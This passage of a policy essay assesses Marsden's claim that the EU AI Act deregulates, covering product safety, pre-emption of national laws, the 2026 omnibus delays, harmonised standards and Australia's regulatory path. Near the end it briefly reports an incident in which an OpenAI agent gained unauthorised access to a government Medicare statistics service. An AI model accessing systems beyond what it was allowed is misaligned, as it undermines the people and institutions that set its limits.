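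AI has also made disinformation easier to produce, as *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) points out. New tools can record where a file came from or mark it as AI-generated, but they cannot show whether its content is true, or whether someone shared it to deceive people or to warn them.

The law has moved closer to what Marsden and Meyer wanted. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, the platform must tell the voter why it removed her post and whether it used automation. She has at least six months to complain, and the platform must not decide her complaint by automated means alone. She can also go to court or take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. The Act still allows a fully automated first decision, so a human moderator might not review her post until she complains.

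The Act deals with the size dilemma by placing heavier duties on larger companies. The smallest firms are exempt from the complaint rules, while platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create and pay for an independent audit every year. This protects new entrants, but harmful niche sites still face lighter rules. The audits also fall short of replicability because the Act does not require auditors to reproduce a platform's past decisions.

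The EU's code of practice on disinformation has also moved from something like option 1 to audited self-regulation backed by statute. When companies adopted it in 2018, its advisory Sounding Board criticised the lack of measurable outcomes. In February 2025, the Commission and the national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from July. Signing is still voluntary, and X left in 2023, but the annual audits of very large platforms now cover the commitments they have signed.

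The Commission's first fine under the Act fits the thesis of *Regulating Code*. Abbas and colleagues report that it fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for deceptive verification practices. These practices were a feature of the platform's design rather than a particular false post. In their survey of 409 laws and policies, they also see new measures since 2023 concentrating more on platform systems. Brown and Marsden had recommended this focus in 2013, though the survey does not show that their book influenced the change.

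Interoperability has made less progress. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that ask, even if no one has proved that these services abused their position. This partly answers Marsden's complaint about competition law. But legislators did not extend the duty to social networks, where Brown and Marsden had been especially worried about users being locked in.

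## The claim that the EU AI Act deregulates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes companies engineer some of their software differently, which is broadly what Brown and Marsden had wanted for platforms. But in June 2023, while legislators were still negotiating it, Marsden argued that the Act would deregulate the AI industry.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, requires transparency for some others and leaves the rest alone. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so a company that sells it to employers in Germany is a good case for testing Marsden's argument.

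### The argument of 2023

The Courier, an Australian newspaper, published Marsden's article just before the European Parliament voted on its version of the Act. He gave three main reasons for calling the law modest:

- It was a product safety law. A separate liability law would deal with consumers' rights more fully.
- It would stop governments from passing stricter laws of their own. He thought Belgium, Germany and France were the likeliest to want them.
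- Most of it would not be enforced for three years, so companies would feel little before 2027.

He also expected weak enforcement, as with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Large American companies had based themselves in Ireland, whose regulator he considered too friendly to business. He thought AI companies should have been celebrating, and that they complained because they always pressed for the weakest possible rules and because some executives misunderstood how the EU makes law.

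Marsden was more cautious in a statement for Monash University's press office that month, saying in *Monash Experts* that the Act "could actually deregulate" the industry "compared to national laws in Europe". Few countries had a law specifically on AI, and the Act clearly adds duties where there was no such law. It deregulates only if it displaces stricter national rules, including ones that governments would otherwise have passed. Most of the argument therefore depends on his second reason.

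Marsden did not object to sharing regulation with industry. In *AI Co-regulation*, slides for a talk in Iceland, he contrasted trams and trains, which governments have regulated strictly since the 1840s, with electric scooters, which are only as safe as their unlicensed riders. He saw AI under the Act as closer to the scooters. As a remedy, he proposed transparency and co-regulatory codes of conduct "with teeth".

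### Product safety and liability

Under EU product safety law, legislators set general requirements, and the manufacturer checks that its product meets them before attaching the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. The maker of the hiring tool will have to manage risks, examine its training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. It will then assess its own compliance, with no outside inspection required before the tool goes on sale. "Modest" therefore fairly describes this part of the Act.

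Other parts of the Act go further than product safety. It bans software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The German tool therefore cannot score how enthusiastic applicants look in a video interview. The Act also lets a rejected applicant ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

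The largest addition concerns general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Parliament's draft already contained some duties for these models when Marsden wrote, but legislators settled the final rules in December 2023. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. They apply however the model is used, so they would cover the developer of a model inside the hiring tool.

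Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, which the Commission approved in 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from industry and civil society. This arrangement is close to what Marsden asked for in Iceland, because signing is voluntary but the duties behind the code are binding. Meta, for example, refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act.

Later events have strengthened Marsden's case on liability. He expected what he called the "AI Liability Act" to fill the gap in 2024–25. The Commission had proposed this directive in 2022 to make it easier to obtain evidence about an AI system and prove that it had caused harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers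 software. But it compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job opportunity. A German applicant whom the tool unfairly rejected would have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

### National laws

Marsden was right about the Act's general effect on national law. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. For example, Germany could not require a special licence to sell the hiring tool. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the Commission's draft might block legitimate national policies in this way.

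Employment is a large exception, however. The final Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and it allows collective agreements to do the same. In Germany, an employer with a works council, which employees elect to represent them, needs the council's consent to its guidelines for selecting recruits. Since 2021 this requirement has explicitly covered guidelines drawn up with AI. The Act does not take this power away from works councils. It is less clear whether the exception would protect a new German law that covered only applicants, because they are not yet the employer's workers.

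Governments have also found some room to legislate outside the exception. Italy passed an AI law in September 2025 with rules on workplaces, the professions and deepfakes. The EU AI Act also leaves the GDPR in place, which Marsden had called the better protection against harmful consumer AI for the next several years. His argument about national law is therefore weak for hiring but stronger for tools that set insurance premiums, which have no comparable exception.

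His comparison with Irish enforcement now looks weak. The GDPR generally gives the lead role to the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base. The AI Act has no such rule for high-risk systems, so German authorities can act against a tool on sale in Germany even if its maker is based in Dublin. Marsden also said in his press statement that the Irish regulator had just stopped Google from launching an AI product, which fits poorly with his complaint that the regulator was passive.

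Central enforcement has also grown faster than he expected. He thought the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, might become a full agency in a decade. It is still not an agency, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, generally makes it the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect and fine these providers. If an American AI company sold German employers a hiring tool built on its own model, the office would usually supervise that company, while German authorities would supervise the employers.

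### When the rules apply

As adopted, the Act would have applied slightly earlier than Marsden predicted. Its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), set start dates from February 2025 to August 2027, with most rules due to apply in August 2026. The omnibus then changed the start dates for the high-risk duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring tools were due to start.

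| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, including emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
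| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay for the hiring tool is sixteen months. It could last longer in practice, because the Act's transitional rules exempt a system already on the market by the start date unless its design later changes significantly. Marsden's forecast of 2027 was correct for high-risk systems, but only because legislators changed the timetable after he made it. It was wrong for the bans and for general-purpose models.

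The omnibus also softened a duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who used AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Legislators maintained that none of the changes lowered the level of protection, but people who apply for jobs before December 2027 lose protections that the original Act would have given them.

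### The case for the Act

Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior official for digital policy, agrees with Marsden that the Act is product safety regulation but considers this a strength. In *Building trust in artificial intelligence*, written for Australian readers, Viola (2024) argued that people would not trust AI unless someone had checked it before use. He thought rules should cover uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which changes too quickly. They should be strict only where a decision can seriously affect someone's life, such as in recruitment, while music recommendations needed little or no regulation. He thought this would protect people without burdening most companies.

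He also wanted developers held accountable when their systems caused harm, and cited the liability rules the EU was then preparing. The Commission has since withdrawn the directive written specifically for AI, which makes this part of his defence much weaker.

Many critics make the opposite complaint from Marsden's, that the Act regulates too much. Silicon Continent's blog post *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* argues that the Act and the GDPR together will cause Europe to miss the AI transformation. The two criticisms are compatible, since a small firm might spend heavily on documenting its hiring tool without helping the applicants the tool wrongly rejects. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* tries to answer both by calling for clearer duties and more consistent procedures, which it distinguishes from deregulation.

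### Harmonised standards as co-regulation

Marsden's most detailed academic work on the Act is *Artificial Intelligence Co-regulation?*, written with Marta Cantero Gamito, a legal scholar at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They presented it as a conference paper before publishing a journal article in 2024. They argue that the Act is a form of co-regulation because it leaves many of its most important decisions to technical standards.

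The Act requires the maker of the hiring tool to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but does not define that level. The Commission asks European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Their committees draft a standard and national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it is presumed to have met the legal requirements the standard covers.

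Companies may prove compliance without following the standards, but this usually costs more and carries more legal risk. The Commission can also write its own specifications if the standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights.

In the conference paper, Marsden and Cantero Gamito saw advantages in this arrangement, including flexibility and expert advice. They also warned of conflicts of interest, poor accountability and a lack of competence to judge human rights. The 2024 article asks whether technical experts are equipped to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable in different settings. An engineer can measure how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but how many rejections society should tolerate is a political and legal question, and the people affected have little say in a standards committee.

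They therefore call for reform of European standard-setting to give civil society groups better representation and more expertise, and to strengthen democratic oversight. This would be difficult. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that members of national standards bodies pay fees and that industry is the largest group at ISO, the main international standards organisation. About a third of CEN's publications come from ISO, and 73 per cent of CENELEC's come from the IEC, ISO's sister body for electrical technology. Adding campaigners to a European committee would give them little influence over standards largely written at ISO or the IEC.

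Gornet and Maxwell raise a more basic objection, which wider participation would not resolve. They argue that no standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because whether someone has violated a right depends on context and is for a court to decide. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 per cent of the men who apply for a warehouse job and 20 per cent of the women, because it favours people who can lift heavy loads. A standard can specify how to measure the gap. A German court would also ask whether the job required that strength and whether the employer could have met its needs in a less discriminatory way, so the same gap could be lawful in one warehouse and unlawful in another.

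Gornet and Maxwell still think standards are useful for spreading good practice, which seems the right role for standards. A presumption of conformity could help the company when a regulator checks its product, but it should not count as proof that an employer treated an applicant fairly.

They also observe that private bodies carry out the whole process, from drafting standards to auditing products, while EU institutions only approve and supervise. More recent research by Hennessy and Mügge finds the Commission much more involved. *European standardization in flux* (June 2026), which draws on documents, conferences and ten interviews, reports that the Commission took an active part in AI working groups, especially on fundamental rights. This involvement would move AI standards towards the government end of Marsden's Beaufort scale. It gives elected governments more indirect influence over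 the text, but Hennessy and Mügge warn that it could damage the legitimacy of the standards system, which depends partly on the system's independence.

The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. That November, *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the drafters had to choose between covering more of the Act's duties and avoiding further delay. In July 2026, legislators gave the missing standards as one of their reasons for the omnibus, along with slow preparations by national governments. The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties start once the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. Legislators made those dates fixed, so the standards bodies at least cannot delay the law again by themselves. Marsden and Cantero Gamito were mainly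 worried about what private experts would write, but so far the experts' delays have done more to weaken the Act.

### The Brussels effect

In his 2023 article, Marsden expected global companies to adjust to the Act in Australia as well as in Europe, an example of the Brussels effect. He did not think Australia needed to copy the law.

He studied the question with George Christou, a politics professor at Warwick, and two co-applicants, Paul Burgess of Monash and Richard Aldrich of Warwick. According to Monash University's *Interrogating the Brussels Effect*, the project aimed to examine the Act as legislators amended it and companies lobbied on "an unprecedented scale". The researchers allowed that the Act might have wide international effects, or that disputes over its form and scope might dilute it.

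In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) considers the AI Act less likely to have wide effects than the GDPR was. Privacy law dealt with familiar problems, whereas nobody knows exactly which risks AI will create. The Act is also largely procedural and leaves many details open, so other countries have no finished model to copy. Crum instead expects "experimentalist governance", in which countries try different rules, watch the results and borrow what works, with the EU learning from others as well as teaching them.

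Crum was making a prediction, since most of the Act did not yet apply. The omnibus has made the prediction more plausible, because companies have little reason to adopt European high-risk rules worldwide before those rules bind them in Europe. Crum also cites work by Marco Almada and Anca Radu, who argue that if the Act does spread, other countries would import a product safety approach that protects fundamental rights poorly, a concern close to Marsden's.

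### Australia's "very low bar"

Marsden ended his 2023 article by telling Australians to observe the Act calmly. He said it would set "a very low bar" for their government to match or exceed. He was judging how little the Act demanded, not predicting what Australia would do, and more than three years later Australia has not passed a comparable law.

According to Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024. It issued a voluntary standard in the meantime. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails and, according to the Centre for Future Work's *Government light touch regulation* (2026), contained no new regulation. The government preferred to apply existing laws and change them where it found a specific gap.

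The policy changed again in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans to put national AI standards into law. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported the plans and said a bill was expected in early 2027. On 10 November, Albanese added plans for safety duties on developers of the most advanced models and a regulator to enforce them. Developers would have to assess risks, secure their models, report incidents and let third parties evaluate the models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the November plan as a response to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government service for Medicare statistics.

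Australia's proposals resemble the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and could go further than them on independent testing. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate such models but leaves the use of outside evaluators mostly to the code of practice. The proposals are still only plans, and Marsden's colleagues at Monash have found gaps in them. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), the software researcher Chetan Arora welcomed mandatory reporting but wanted developers to document what an AI agent may do without human approval. Geoff Webb, a data scientist, wanted the law to make clear that developers and users of AI are legally responsible for what it does.

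Marsden does not appear to have publicly revisited his deregulation claim since the omnibus. In Monash University's *AI friend or foe*, a 2025 article, he took more interest in a "digital duty of care", which would require platforms to use AI to find and remove harmful content. The government has since released a draft bill on such a duty. The duty would fit his older work on regulation by code, since platforms would have to change how their software operates, but it would also depend on automated filters, whose mistakes he and Meyer warned about in 2019.

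From 10 December 2026, an Australian employer with the same hiring tool will have to disclose it in its privacy policy. The new rule applies to organisations covered by the Privacy Act when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone, even if a person reviews the result (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). It does not require anyone to test the tool for bias. In Germany, the AI Act will not require such testing until December 2027.
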